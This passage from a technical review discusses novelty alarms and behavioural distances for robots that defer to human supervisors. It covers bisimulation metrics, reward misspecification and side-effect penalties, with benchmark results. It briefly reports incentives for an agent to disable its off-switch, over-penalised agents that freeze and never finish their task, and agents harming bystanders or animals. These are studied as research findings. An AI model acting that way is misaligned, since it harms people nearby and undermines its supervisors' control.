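| After one step | 1 |
| After two steps | 1/2 |
| After three steps or more, or never | 1/3 |

The final image shows sand on the ground in both of the first two cases, so only the load's height in the first image distinguishes them. Training therefore favours an encoder that retains information about the sand while it is falling. With a lookahead of $K$ steps, this effect starts no earlier than $K-1$ steps before impact.

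It is also weak if accidents are rare. If the robot is stuck on 1% of recorded steps, keeping the landed sand reduces the one-step loss by about 0.02, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a blind guess between two actions. At one step in 10,000, the reduction is about 0.0004. An encoder with limited capacity may use it for something else.

Water doesn't change the prediction at any time horizon, because the wheels turn as before, so the encoder can discard it before, during and after the fall. The encoder can also discard falling steel, because no pair of images spans the impact. If the robot could dodge the steel, the surviving recordings would contain evidence of it, because a robot that is still running must have moved out of the way. Whether the load is water or steel, a robot in a familiar position gets a novelty score of zero and drives on under it.

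AC-State's guarantee does not cover these cases, because Lamb and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. They note that this excludes robots that become permanently stuck or damaged. A hanging load and a falling one can also look identical to an encoder that receives one image at a time, like the E3B encoder in Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiments.

Recordings of a careful driver can help the encoder keep hazards. The theory requires the recorded actions to be independent of exogenous features, because otherwise those features help to predict the actions and the encoder may keep them. Suppose a driver waits nine times out of ten while a truck crosses, and otherwise goes or waits with equal probability. If the robot is one metre further on after two steps, the probability that the first action was "go" is 1/2 if there was no truck, but 1/10 if a truck crossed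 during the first step. The truck is therefore worth keeping even if it never hits anything. The encoder will also keep anything else the driver reacts to, such as a colleague the driver always slows down to greet, and an unfamiliar colleague would then cause a false alarm.

### Three repairs and their false alarms

*Reward prediction* trains the encoder to keep the water, but only at the moment it ruins the parcel. Keeping the water before then also requires forward prediction. Luo and colleagues describe both conditions together, so the vector must predict the reward and the next vector. If the next vector has to show that the parcel is about to get wet, the current one has to include the falling water, and so on back to the start of the fall. This works only if the recordings contain ruined parcels and penalise them. For steel, the recordings must also count the crash itself as a loss.

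The false alarms come from exogenous features that change the reward but not the best action. If rain reduces the payment for every delivery by the same amount, the encoder has to retain information about rain. The first wet day will then look unfamiliar, although a supervisor could do nothing about the rain.

*Forward prediction* without rewards helps with sand. The robot's position alone isn't enough to predict whether "go" will work, so the encoder has to include the landed sand, and then whatever predicts its landing. Forward prediction doesn't help with water, because the robot's position is just as predictable when the vector leaves water out. It probably adds few false alarms, judging by the random dot. But if the load falls without warning, including it makes the next vector harder to predict, so the same loss also pushes the encoder to leave it out.

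Predicting the whole next image instead of the next vector would keep all three loads. But it would also keep the television, the clock and, as Lamb and colleagues point out, every arrangement of cars beyond the freeway barrier, which would bring back the false alarms of a generic distance.

*A separate monitor* leaves the controllable encoder unchanged and checks for exogenous change with its own features, reference set and threshold. It can detect a load that no recording contains, provided its features register the load. If it reacts to any unfamiliar change, false alarms become frequent as features are added. With 20 harmless background features that each look unfamiliar 1% of the time, independently, at least one looks unfamiliar 18% of the time.

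A narrower monitor could react only to objects whose predicted path crosses the robot's within a few seconds. It would ignore the television and the traffic beyond the barrier, but it would need several images to estimate speed, and near misses would still set it off. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per 10,000 checks adds up to about 29 in an eight-hour shift. An alarm should make the robot stop or back away instead of asking for help, because a falling load will land before anyone answers.

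## Do learned behavioural distances ignore irrelevant change?

If a new background changes neither the rewards nor the transitions, the exact bisimulation distance between the old and new views is zero, as with the poster in the running example. A novelty alarm based on this distance would stay silent. But a robot with a camera uses an encoder that approximates the distance, so only experiments can show whether its alarm stays silent.

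### Which distances make the promise

Luo and colleagues prove the result for exogenous block MDPs, where the background changes by itself and affects neither the rewards nor what the agent's actions do. The calculation starts with every distance at zero. In each round, two images of the same situation with different backgrounds have matching rewards, because rewards don't depend on the background. The shipping plan can then pair next images that again show the same situation, and the previous round put such pairs at distance zero. The average distance under this plan is zero, so the distance between the original two images stays at zero. The proof covers backgrounds no agent has seen, because the equation depends only on rewards and transitions.

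The on-policy metric keeps this property if the policy takes the same actions whatever the background. MICo generally loses it, unless the policy and the transitions are both deterministic, because it can give an image a positive distance even from itself. If the policy ignores the background, the MICo distance between the two images equals each image's distance from itself, so the reduced MICo distance between them is zero.

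All the learned methods that Luo and colleagues tested approximate the on-policy metric or a relative of MICo rather than the original metric, which has the strongest guarantee but requires a maximum over all actions.

### The video experiments of 2020

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced DBC in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* and tested it on nine simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Backgrounds were plain or showed drifting coloured circles or natural video. SLAC, which learns to reconstruct its images, generally did best on plain backgrounds. When the circles were added, DBC's scores held steady while the other methods' scores began to fall. With video, DBC did substantially better than all four competitors. An agent trained with circles could also cope with video.

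They also plotted the encoded images on a two-dimensional map. Images of similar robot poses landed close together even when their backgrounds looked completely different, whereas an encoder trained to reconstruct images put the same pairs far apart. This is close to a test of a novelty score, but a map with a few chosen pairs can't show how often the score would flag an image as novel.

In a driving simulator, the DBC agent covered 179 metres on average. DeepMDP, a method with no metric, covered 107 metres, but its crashes were less severe. SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm with no special training for its encoder, covered 123 metres. The video experiments did not include a plain SAC agent, so they do not measure how much the videos hinder an ordinary agent.

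Bertran and colleagues later tested a bisimulation loss with video backgrounds and moving cameras. Adding it to ordinary data augmentation helped in some environments and made no difference in the others.

### Five metrics against two plain baselines

Luo and colleagues tested whether the metric itself was responsible for such gains. They compared DBC, MICo, RAP, SimSR and DBC-normed (the version of DBC with capped vectors) with two baselines that use no metric. In the SAC baseline, the encoder learns only from the reward signal. DeepMDP adds reward prediction and self-prediction, the prediction of the next encoded vector from the current vector and the action.

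The agents received numbers such as joint angles in 20 tasks and images in 14. The study covered 370 combinations of task and distraction:

- 200 added random numbers to the true ones, at ten settings for each of the 20 tasks.
- 84 used images with six backgrounds: plain, a still picture or a driving video in grey or colour, and random static.
- 30 mixed the random numbers into the true ones, so that no single input was pure noise.
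- 56 tested image-based agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

The background filled between 93% and 99.7% of each image. Each combination had 12 runs for numeric inputs and five for images. The table shows the average of the per-task scores, which can't exceed 1,000. The first column gives results under the strongest noise, which consisted of 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8.

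| Method | Numbers with strong noise | Images, plain | Images, grey video | Images, random static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 502 | 675 | 654 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 661 | 529 |
| DBC | 304 | 513 | 288 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 692 | 481 | 465 |
| MICo | 552 | 707 | 709 | 526 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 |
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 649 | 564 |

Grey video, the usual test in earlier papers, was easy. It lowered SAC's score by only 21 points, so an agent can do well on it without any special protection against distraction. Random static was much harder, and Luo and colleagues say this surprising result needs further study.

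DBC came last in every column. The main charts of the 2020 paper show three tasks: spinning an object with a finger, running as a cheetah and walking. With grey video, DBC scored 0, 76 and 147 on these tasks, while plain SAC scored 977, 360 and 650. Luo and colleagues note that earlier evaluations also reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

RAP has the best averages on images, but they are weak evidence about metrics. Its published settings weight the part of the distance that compares vectors by one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables metric learning. RAP also leads with grey video only because of a single reaching task, where it scored 972 and no other method passed 314. Without that task, MICo would have come first.

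### Where SimSR's advantage came from

SimSR has a large lead on noisy numerical inputs, and its scores barely changed with the strength of the noise. When the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.2 to 8, SimSR's average score went from 834 to 843, while SAC's fell from 683 to 502. But SimSR also uses self-prediction and scales every vector to length 1, so its lead might not come from the metric.

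Luo and colleagues tested this on six of the numeric tasks with the strongest noise. They added layer normalization to the output of every method's encoder, rescaling the numbers within each vector to a standard spread.

| Method | Average without layer normalization | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
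| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding normalization alone let DeepMDP match SimSR's performance without any metric. The same change did not improve SimSR, probably because its vectors already had a fixed length. Removing self-prediction from a simplified SimSR made it perform much worse. Self-prediction and normalization together therefore seem to explain most of SimSR's advantage.

When the random numbers were mixed into the true ones, every method's scores fell sharply as the noise grew, even with layer normalization. DeepMDP and SimSR again held up better than the rest.

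### The denoising factor

A high score doesn't show that the encoder has dropped the background, because the policy network can learn to ignore the parts of a vector that encode it. A distance between vectors still includes those parts, so Luo and colleagues also measured the vectors directly.

They took states that the agent visited and created new observations of each one with different noise. Let $\text{Pos}$ be the average distance between the vectors for two such observations of the same state, and $\text{Neg}$ the average distance between the vectors for two states drawn at random from the agent's experience. The denoising factor is

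$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

A value of 1 means that changing the noise doesn't move the vector. A value of 0 means that changing the noise moves it as far as switching to a random other state does, and a value of 0.8 means that it moves one ninth as far.

SimSR had the highest denoising factor on most of the noisy numeric tasks, as well as the highest scores. But agents that behave differently visit different states, which affects the measure, and several losses shape each encoder at once. To isolate the metric, Luo and colleagues had a SAC agent collect the data and trained a separate encoder on them with the metric loss alone. They used the same six numeric tasks and found that:

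- The metric loss alone removed some of the noise, but less than self-prediction alone.
- Layer normalization helped the self-predicting encoder a lot and the metric encoders only a little.
- Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

MICo's denoising factor stayed fairly low. Luo and colleagues link this to its nonzero self-distance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MICo can store the self-distance in the length of a vector. A perfectly trained encoder could therefore give two observations of the same state the same vector and still match the MICo distance, which would make the denoising factor 1.

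The noise in these six tasks was resampled at every step. Self-prediction pushes an encoder to drop what it can't predict, so its advantage over the metric may be smaller when the background is predictable, as with a looping video or a wall clock.

### What this means for an alarm

The study gives little reason to expect that adding a metric loss would reduce false alarms. Self-prediction with normalization filtered the noise at least as well and took about the same computing time. But the distance between self-predicting vectors has no fixed relation to reward, so the bisimulation metric's value bounds don't apply to it. A designer would have to choose the threshold by experiment, as with any generic distance.

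An encoder with a good denoising factor can still set off false novelty alarms. The factor compares the effect of noise with the distance between random states, while a novelty score uses the distance to the nearest stored state, which is usually much smaller. Suppose random states are 1 apart on average and the denoising factor is 0.9. A new background then moves a vector by about 0.053. If familiar states are on average 0.01 from their nearest neighbour, the 2014 rule sets the threshold at three times that distance, or 0.03. The alarm would probably go off for most states seen against the new background, even though the encoder had filtered out most of the change.

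Varied noise in the reference set increases the distances between stored states, which raises the threshold. Poor denoising then causes missed hazards instead, as when a screen of static hid the box from the robot. The factor also doesn't penalise an encoder for discarding too much information. An encoder that recorded only whether the robot was upright would score a perfect 1, provided the robot sometimes fell over.

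All seven methods did poorly when they trained with one still picture as the background and were tested with another. Training with video backgrounds gave them more variety to learn from. They then lost little performance on new grey videos, but considerably more on new coloured ones.

Raising an alarm at the new picture would be correct, because the agent performs worse there. The exact bisimulation distance would still be zero, since every action has the same effect as before. The on-policy distance can be nonzero, as it is for a robot that sidesteps whenever it sees a poster. Perfect invariance to such a change is therefore desirable in a novelty score only if the policy is also invariant to it.

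### Measuring false alarms directly

No published study appears to have measured how often a learned bisimulation distance wrongly flags a harmless change as novel. The DBC paper left detecting changed conditions to future work. Zhang and colleagues judged their 2025 revision of the on-policy metric by task scores.

The closest example, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), uses a different kind of detector. The researchers trained a simulated drone to avoid obstacles and proved a bound on its average cost. The cost of a flight ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the drone flies closer to obstacles. Their detector raises an alarm when the costs of several flights give strong evidence that the average now exceeds the bound.

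They then changed the layout to four randomly placed obstacles, which left the average cost within 0.02 of its training value. Two generic detectors, based on the policy network's output scores for the available manoeuvres, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%. However, the generic detectors were better at catching small increases in cost.

A cost-based detector can't be used to decide when to defer, because the costs are available only after the drone has flown, and perhaps crashed. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead. A behavioural distance could supply such a prediction, since a small distance to a known state limits how much worse the new state can be.

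Any such test also has to account for time, because many novelty scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a fault begins partway through, comparing scores before and after it can mistake this drift for detection of the fault. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. Eight of them appeared to detect a fault in this way in runs that had none.

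Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each faulty run with a clean twin at the same time step. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the faulty steps, their own detector flagged the smallest share of clean steps of the 15 detectors, but that share was still 12.8%. The detector families they list don't include bisimulation metrics, and their clean twins contain no harmless changes, so the study doesn't fill the gap.

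A simulator could fill it, because it can show the same physical state in front of any background. A test could run as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and the encoder, and fill the reference set from ordinary runs.
2. Use separate ordinary runs to set a threshold that flags 1% of states.
3. Take states from new runs that the alarm does not flag, and show each one again in front of an unseen background with everything else unchanged. Record how often the alarm now goes off.
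4. Let the agent act in front of each new background. Count an alarm as false only if the agent performs as well as before.
5. Keep the old background and add a visible change that matters, such as a patch of ice. Record how often the same threshold catches it, since an alarm that never went off would otherwise get a perfect result.

The comparison should include encoders trained with the metric loss alone, with self-prediction alone and with both, as well as a frozen general-purpose image encoder. In a small grid world, it could also include the exact distance.

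The number of different backgrounds matters more than the number of images, because frames from one video are nearly identical. If an alarm never goes off on $n$ independent backgrounds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. The collection that Luo and colleagues used has 90 test clips, so even zero false alarms would only show that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clips.

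The test should also report alarms per episode, because a low false alarm rate per step can still affect most episodes. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, 63% of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one if the alarms were independent.

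## Which hazards can a reward-based distance not see?

State C, where moving forward breaks a vase without reducing the reward, is at distance 0 from K. More data would not change this, because 0 is the exact distance. The state after the breakage, P′, is the same as P except for the shards on the floor.

Every action in P and P′ earns 1 and ends the episode, so P and P′ are at distance 0. K and C give the same rewards, and sidestepping ends the episode in both. Moving forward leads from K to P and from C to P′, but transporting probability from P to P′ adds no distance, so K and C are also at distance 0.

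No threshold can therefore flag C without also flagging K, because both are at distance 0 from K. The on-policy bisimulation distance between C and K is also 0 for any policy that acts the same way in both. The distance would be 0.9 under a policy that stepped aside for vases, but training on this reward gives a policy no reason to do so.

The same invariance stops the alarm from going off for the poster. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot. A bisimulation can group the robot's observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, leaving out the wallpaper. If the reward counts only clean dishes, the grouping can also leave out a toddler on the kitchen floor, as long as the toddler doesn't get in the robot's way.

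In *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022), a robot shares a space with two people, and the bisimulation keeps only the first person's position relative to the robot. The paper counts this as robustness, because errors about the second person's position cannot lower the controller's performance. But performance here means reward, so a robot that bumped into the second person would lose no reward unless the reward function penalised the collision.

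*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) reports a similar loss in an encoder trained with DBC, the 2020 bisimulation method, in a two-dimensional maze. The encoder's vectors were much less sensitive to $y$ when the reward depended only on the $x$ coordinate than when the reward was for approaching a fixed goal. A robot with the less sensitive encoder could drive a long way in the $y$ direction and still compute only a small distance from its starting point.

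### Four kinds of change

Which distances can detect a hazard depends on whether the robot's actions can change the hazard and whether the hazard affects the written reward. The table assumes that the distances are exact and that the encoders work as they should in theory.

| | It affects the written reward | It does not affect the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can change it | Crates that fall on the parcel if the robot brushes against them. Bisimulation and controllable-feature distances detect them. | A vase in the robot's path. Controllable-feature distances detect it, and so does the number of steps back to a state with the vase intact. Bisimulation distances do not. |
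| The robot cannot change it | Water falling from a crane onto the parcel. Bisimulation distances detect it, but controllable-feature distances can miss it. | Smoke drifting out of a room that the robot passes. Only a generic distance detects it, if the smoke alters enough of the image. |

Some methods try to cover the vase case by removing the reward from the definition of distance. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) keeps the bisimulation metric's recursion but replaces "earns the same reward" with "gives the agent the same control over the next step".

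Bastankhah and colleagues use empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent learns a set of skills, each a different policy, and a network is trained to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state. To do this, the network must encode whatever the skills can change. In three simulated environments, the encoded vectors varied at least 1,000 times as much with the features that matter for control as with added noise.

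Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the encoding of the later state gives different vectors to any two states that differ in what the agent controls or in what affects its control. The main conditions are that outcomes are deterministic and that the agent can reach both states from a common starting point. An intact vase and a broken one would then get different vectors even without a reward for vases.

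The method can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose that in two states, one action always leads to a safe place and another always leads to a pit. A third action leads to the pit 20% of the time in the first state and 50% of the time in the second. The skills never use the third action, because its outcome reveals less about which skill the agent chose. The encoder can therefore merge the two states, even though the third action is much more dangerous in the second.

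### Counting the alarms

Suppose a robot meets 1,000 changed states. Only the appearance has changed in 900 of them, the reward has changed in 90, and the remaining 10 contain a hazard that the reward does not account for.

A generic detector that flags every change catches all 100 states that matter and raises 900 false alarms. An exact bisimulation detector with a threshold of 0 catches the 90 reward changes, raises no false alarms and misses all 10 unrewarded hazards. These misses are systematic, so the detector would miss any further unrewarded hazards too. It would still look excellent on an overall score, with 90% of important changes caught and no false alarms.

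Which detector is better depends on how much harm a missed hazard does. If each needless question does one unit of harm, the generic detector does 900 units. The bisimulation detector does ten times the harm of a missed hazard, so it is better only if that harm is below 90 units. This might be true of a broken vase, but not of an injured toddler.

### What the written reward leaves open

The vase is an example of reward misspecification, where the written reward differs from what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind, rather than as the definition of what they want.

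In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and targets. The real world also contains lava. The true reward adds up features of the robot's path, such as the time spent on each terrain, with an unknown weight on each feature. Writing $w$ for a candidate set of true weights and $\tilde{w}$ for the weights that Alice wrote, the robot's belief after reading her reward is

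$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count when the robot follows Alice's reward on the training map, $\beta$ expresses how good a designer she is, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ corrects for how well other written rewards would have done there. Since the training map has no lava, the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every term. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, reading the reward doesn't change its belief about lava.

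A distance built from the written reward discards that uncertainty. Suppose Alice's program gives a reward of 0.1 for dirt and also for any terrain it doesn't recognise. If lava doesn't affect the robot's movement, the bisimulation distance between a lava tile and the same tile covered in dirt is 0. But if the true reward for lava could be anything from −1 to 1, the distance under the true reward could be 1.1 or more. Alice's accidental 0.1 enters the calculation as if she had considered lava and judged it as good as dirt.

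Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample several plausible rewards and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It still mostly avoided lava in a harder test, where it received only 50 noisy numbers per tile and the designer's reward came from a regression on 1,000 samples each of dirt, grass and target. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as one of the known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

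This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Deferring to a person is a better way to handle the same uncertainty, since asking about the gold takes only as long as the person needs to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important.

Their method also needs a space of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each tile, probably no weighted sum of them would express "avoid lava".

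How inverse reward design treats vases depends on whether the training building had any. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. If the designer forgot to penalise breakage in a building full of vases, the robot would take the omission as evidence that breakage is acceptable. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for several environments. Each environment with a new kind of terrain can settle another reward weight, but only if the designer writes the right reward for that environment.

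### Adding rewards to the distance

One remedy is to measure the distance under several rewards at once, either samples from a belief like the robot's above or auxiliary rewards that a designer adds. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the distance becomes

$$D(s,t) = \max_a \Big( \max_i |r_i(s,a) - r_i(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(D)\big(P(s,a), P(t,a)\big) \Big)$$

With the written reward and an auxiliary penalty of 1 for breaking anything, moving forward earns an auxiliary reward of −1 in C and 0 in K. C is now at distance 1 from K, the same as D, and the poster is still at distance 0. Tao and colleagues' value bound for a single reward holds for every reward in the list, so a small $D$ means that the robot can do about equally well from both states under each reward.

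The alternative of computing a separate distance for each reward and taking the largest can miss differences in how rewards combine. Suppose moving forward in one state either breaks a vase and soaks a parcel or does no damage, with equal probability. In another state, it either breaks the vase or soaks the parcel, but never both, again with equal probability. Each kind of damage is equally likely in both states, so both separate distances are 0. If the penalties are 1 each and arrive one step later, $D$ is 0.9, because every possible outcome in one state differs from every outcome in the other. $D$ also limits the difference in value for any weighted average of the listed rewards.

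Computing $D$ takes about as much work as computing one bisimulation metric, since only the reward term changes. Choosing and measuring the rewards takes more work. The robot needs a way to detect breakage, and a penalty for breakage doesn't make $D$ sensitive to the toddler or the smoke. Adding more rewards eventually brings back the false alarms. If the list includes a reward for every visible feature, one of them depends on the poster, and A is as far from K as C is.

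A designer can also train the policy to do well under the worst of a range of plausible rewards, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does. Such a policy might go round the vase without asking, but only if the range includes a reward that penalises breaking it.

### Penalising lost options

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation need no list of valuable objects. They penalise actions that change what the agent could do afterwards.

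Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the average of $\gamma^{H}$ for the best travelling policy, where $H$ is the number of steps the trip takes. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state $s'$:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

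If a robot can go anywhere in a building with one vase, breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, because the vase is intact in half of them. Without discounting, the penalty is therefore 1/2. With two vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 and breaking the second adds another 1/4. A simpler penalty based only on whether the robot can return to its starting state reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so it gives the robot no reason to spare the second.

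The baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. An agent that compared reachability with the starting state took the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt to be smashed. Both faults disappeared when each action was compared with doing nothing for that one step. In a third world, where the shortest path pushes a box irretrievably into a corner, relative reachability raised a scaled safety score from 0 to nearly 1.

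But if a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash. The coffee would spill anyway, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling it. The exact method also needs a simulator of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the reachability between every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs for a million states.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachability with the value of several auxiliary rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent the reward

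$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off would gain future options by disabling the switch, and the penalty discourages that too.

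The auxiliary rewards can be random, and five were enough in the world with the box. That world is one of five small grid worlds, each testing for a different side effect or bad incentive. The full method got the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability did so in three and an ordinary learning agent in two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well if it used the same baseline and penalised gains, so the gap is weak evidence about which quantity to preserve.

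Random rewards would not work in the distance $D$, because some of them would depend on the poster. AUP avoids this problem by comparing two actions in the same state. The poster stays on the wall whether the robot moves or waits, so it makes little difference to the penalty, whereas the vase survives only if the robot waits. A robot could use the penalty to decide when to defer, by asking before any action whose penalty is much larger than that action's penalty in familiar states. The experiments did not test this, because they used the penalty only to train the agents.

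Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had introduced the game as a benchmark for side effects, which it called a large and unsolved problem. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain cells, and a hidden score measures harm by how much the agent disturbs the green cells. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, produced by an encoder that compressed the screen to one number. A comparison agent was penalised using a generic distance, the number of cells that differed from their starting values.

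| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Agent with the generic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build while other cells spread at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

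In the first three tasks, nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it, so penalizing change is almost the same as penalizing harm. In the last task, cells change by themselves, and the generic penalty penalized the agent for changes it had not caused. AUP's results also varied. In a separate test of different settings on the first task, AUP still left just over half of the side effects. Adding more auxiliary rewards made the agent worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

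Computing time rose from six GPU-hours per run to eight. Excess caution is harder to control. When $\lambda$ was too high, the SafeLife agent stopped moving. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary reward, so the agent never finished the task once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ during operation to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target, but someone must notice and report each harm.

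The 2020 paper also proves a bound that covers rewards nobody has written down. If the agent can be sure of getting from one state to another and back, with neither trip taking more than $k$ steps, then for every reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, the two optimal values differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, the bound is 2.7 out of a possible 10. A short way back therefore partly protects unstated values, with the same caveats as any temporal distance. Breaking a vase cannot be undone, so the bound gives no protection in that case.

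### Two distances at once

An alarm can also go off when either a bisimulation distance or a generic distance is large. If the generic detector flags every change, the combined alarm is no better than the generic detector alone and raises the same 900 false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the generic detector might flag 5% of the harmless changes and 40% of the unrewarded hazards. The combined alarm would then catch the 90 reward changes and 4 of the 10 hazards, with 45 false alarms. The generic detector adds 49 alarms, or about 12 for each hazard it catches.

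Those rates may be optimistic, since even the frozen general-purpose encoder that Yang and colleagues tested was poor at detecting new kinds of thing in a familiar setting.

A controllable-feature distance may complement a reward-based distance better, though it would still miss the smoke and would flag harmless things that the robot can move, such as chairs. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong combine the two ideas by training one encoder on both a bisimulation loss and predicting the agent's actions. The action loss needs no reward, so it can preserve features that the bisimulation loss would discard. But the two losses share one set of vectors, and one threshold has to work for both. Separate encoders with separate thresholds avoid that conflict but take more computation.

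### The case for fewer alarms

A detector that flags more hazards can lead a supervisor to catch fewer, because the supervisor may not have time to check every alarm. Suppose a supervisor can properly examine 100 alarms. If a detector flags all 1,000 changes, 100 random checks will find about 9 reward changes and 1 unrewarded hazard. The bisimulation detector misses the unrewarded hazards but raises only 90 alarms, all for reward changes, so the supervisor can examine every one and catch about nine times as many problems. A supervisor who keeps finding harmless posters may also start approving everything or switch the alarm off. Turner and colleagues warn of similar pressure on developers, who may cut corners on safety if a side-effect penalty lowers performance.

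This argument is strong against flagging every change but weaker against adding a few chosen signals. An auxiliary penalty for breakage that covered 6 of the 10 hazards would raise the number of alarms from 90 to 96, and the supervisor would still have time for all of them.

Another objection is that no detector can protect values that nobody has specified or represented. The results on side effects partly answer the objection about specification. Nobody told the SafeLife agent that green cells mattered, but it still spared many of them because destroying a pattern tends to reduce what an agent can achieve under many different rewards. An agent can also find evidence of what people value in the state of a building. Turner and colleagues describe another method in which the agent infers from intact vases that people have been taking care not to break them.

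Carbon monoxide doesn't show up in a camera image, so no distance computed from that image can respond to it. An encoder can also drop a hazard that the image does show. If a designer trains the encoder on the written reward and adds the breakage penalty afterwards, the vase may already be missing from its vectors. The auxiliary rewards therefore have to be in place while the encoder is learning.

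An agent can represent a harm and still not avoid it or ask about it. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will give something up to avoid killing animals. Of the four models that had also taken a test of compassion towards animals when booking travel, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on HarvestBench. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained variants learned to ask the user when a new task didn't make clear which contact was meant.

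## Can a distance learned from limited data judge what lies outside that data?

Suppose the robot in the running example reaches a new state F, which looks like K except that the floor is wet. Moving forward from F makes the robot fall, which ends the episode with no reward. The true bisimulation distance from K to F is 0.9, because moving forward from K leads to a reward of 1 one step later. The exact metric would therefore raise the alarm, unlike with the vase. But the robot has only an encoder trained on recordings of dry floors. That training did not require the encoder to represent the shine on wet tiles, so it may map F to the same vector as K and give F a novelty score of 0.

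### The circle

An agent can compute the pixel distance between two images exactly, even when one is unlike anything it has seen. A behavioural distance depends on the rewards and next states that follow each image. The agent has not observed these for a new state, so it has to predict them from the state's appearance. The predictor is learned from the same data that define what is familiar, so it is least reliable on unfamiliar states, where detecting novelty matters most. Its errors can make a new state seem close to familiar ones.

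The encoder may still generalise to F if the recordings include falls on wet floors in another corridor. But it has no basis for predicting the effect of something that never varied in the data.

Every learned component has this weakness, including the policy whose mistakes the alarm is supposed to catch. This makes the problem worse, because the alarm and the policy can fail on the same states. Suppose the policy goes badly wrong in 5% of new states. If the alarm misses a tenth of those at random, 0.5% of new states are both dangerous and unflagged. An alarm that shares the policy's encoder will tend to miss the states where the encoder misled the policy, and in the worst case it leaves the full 5% unflagged.

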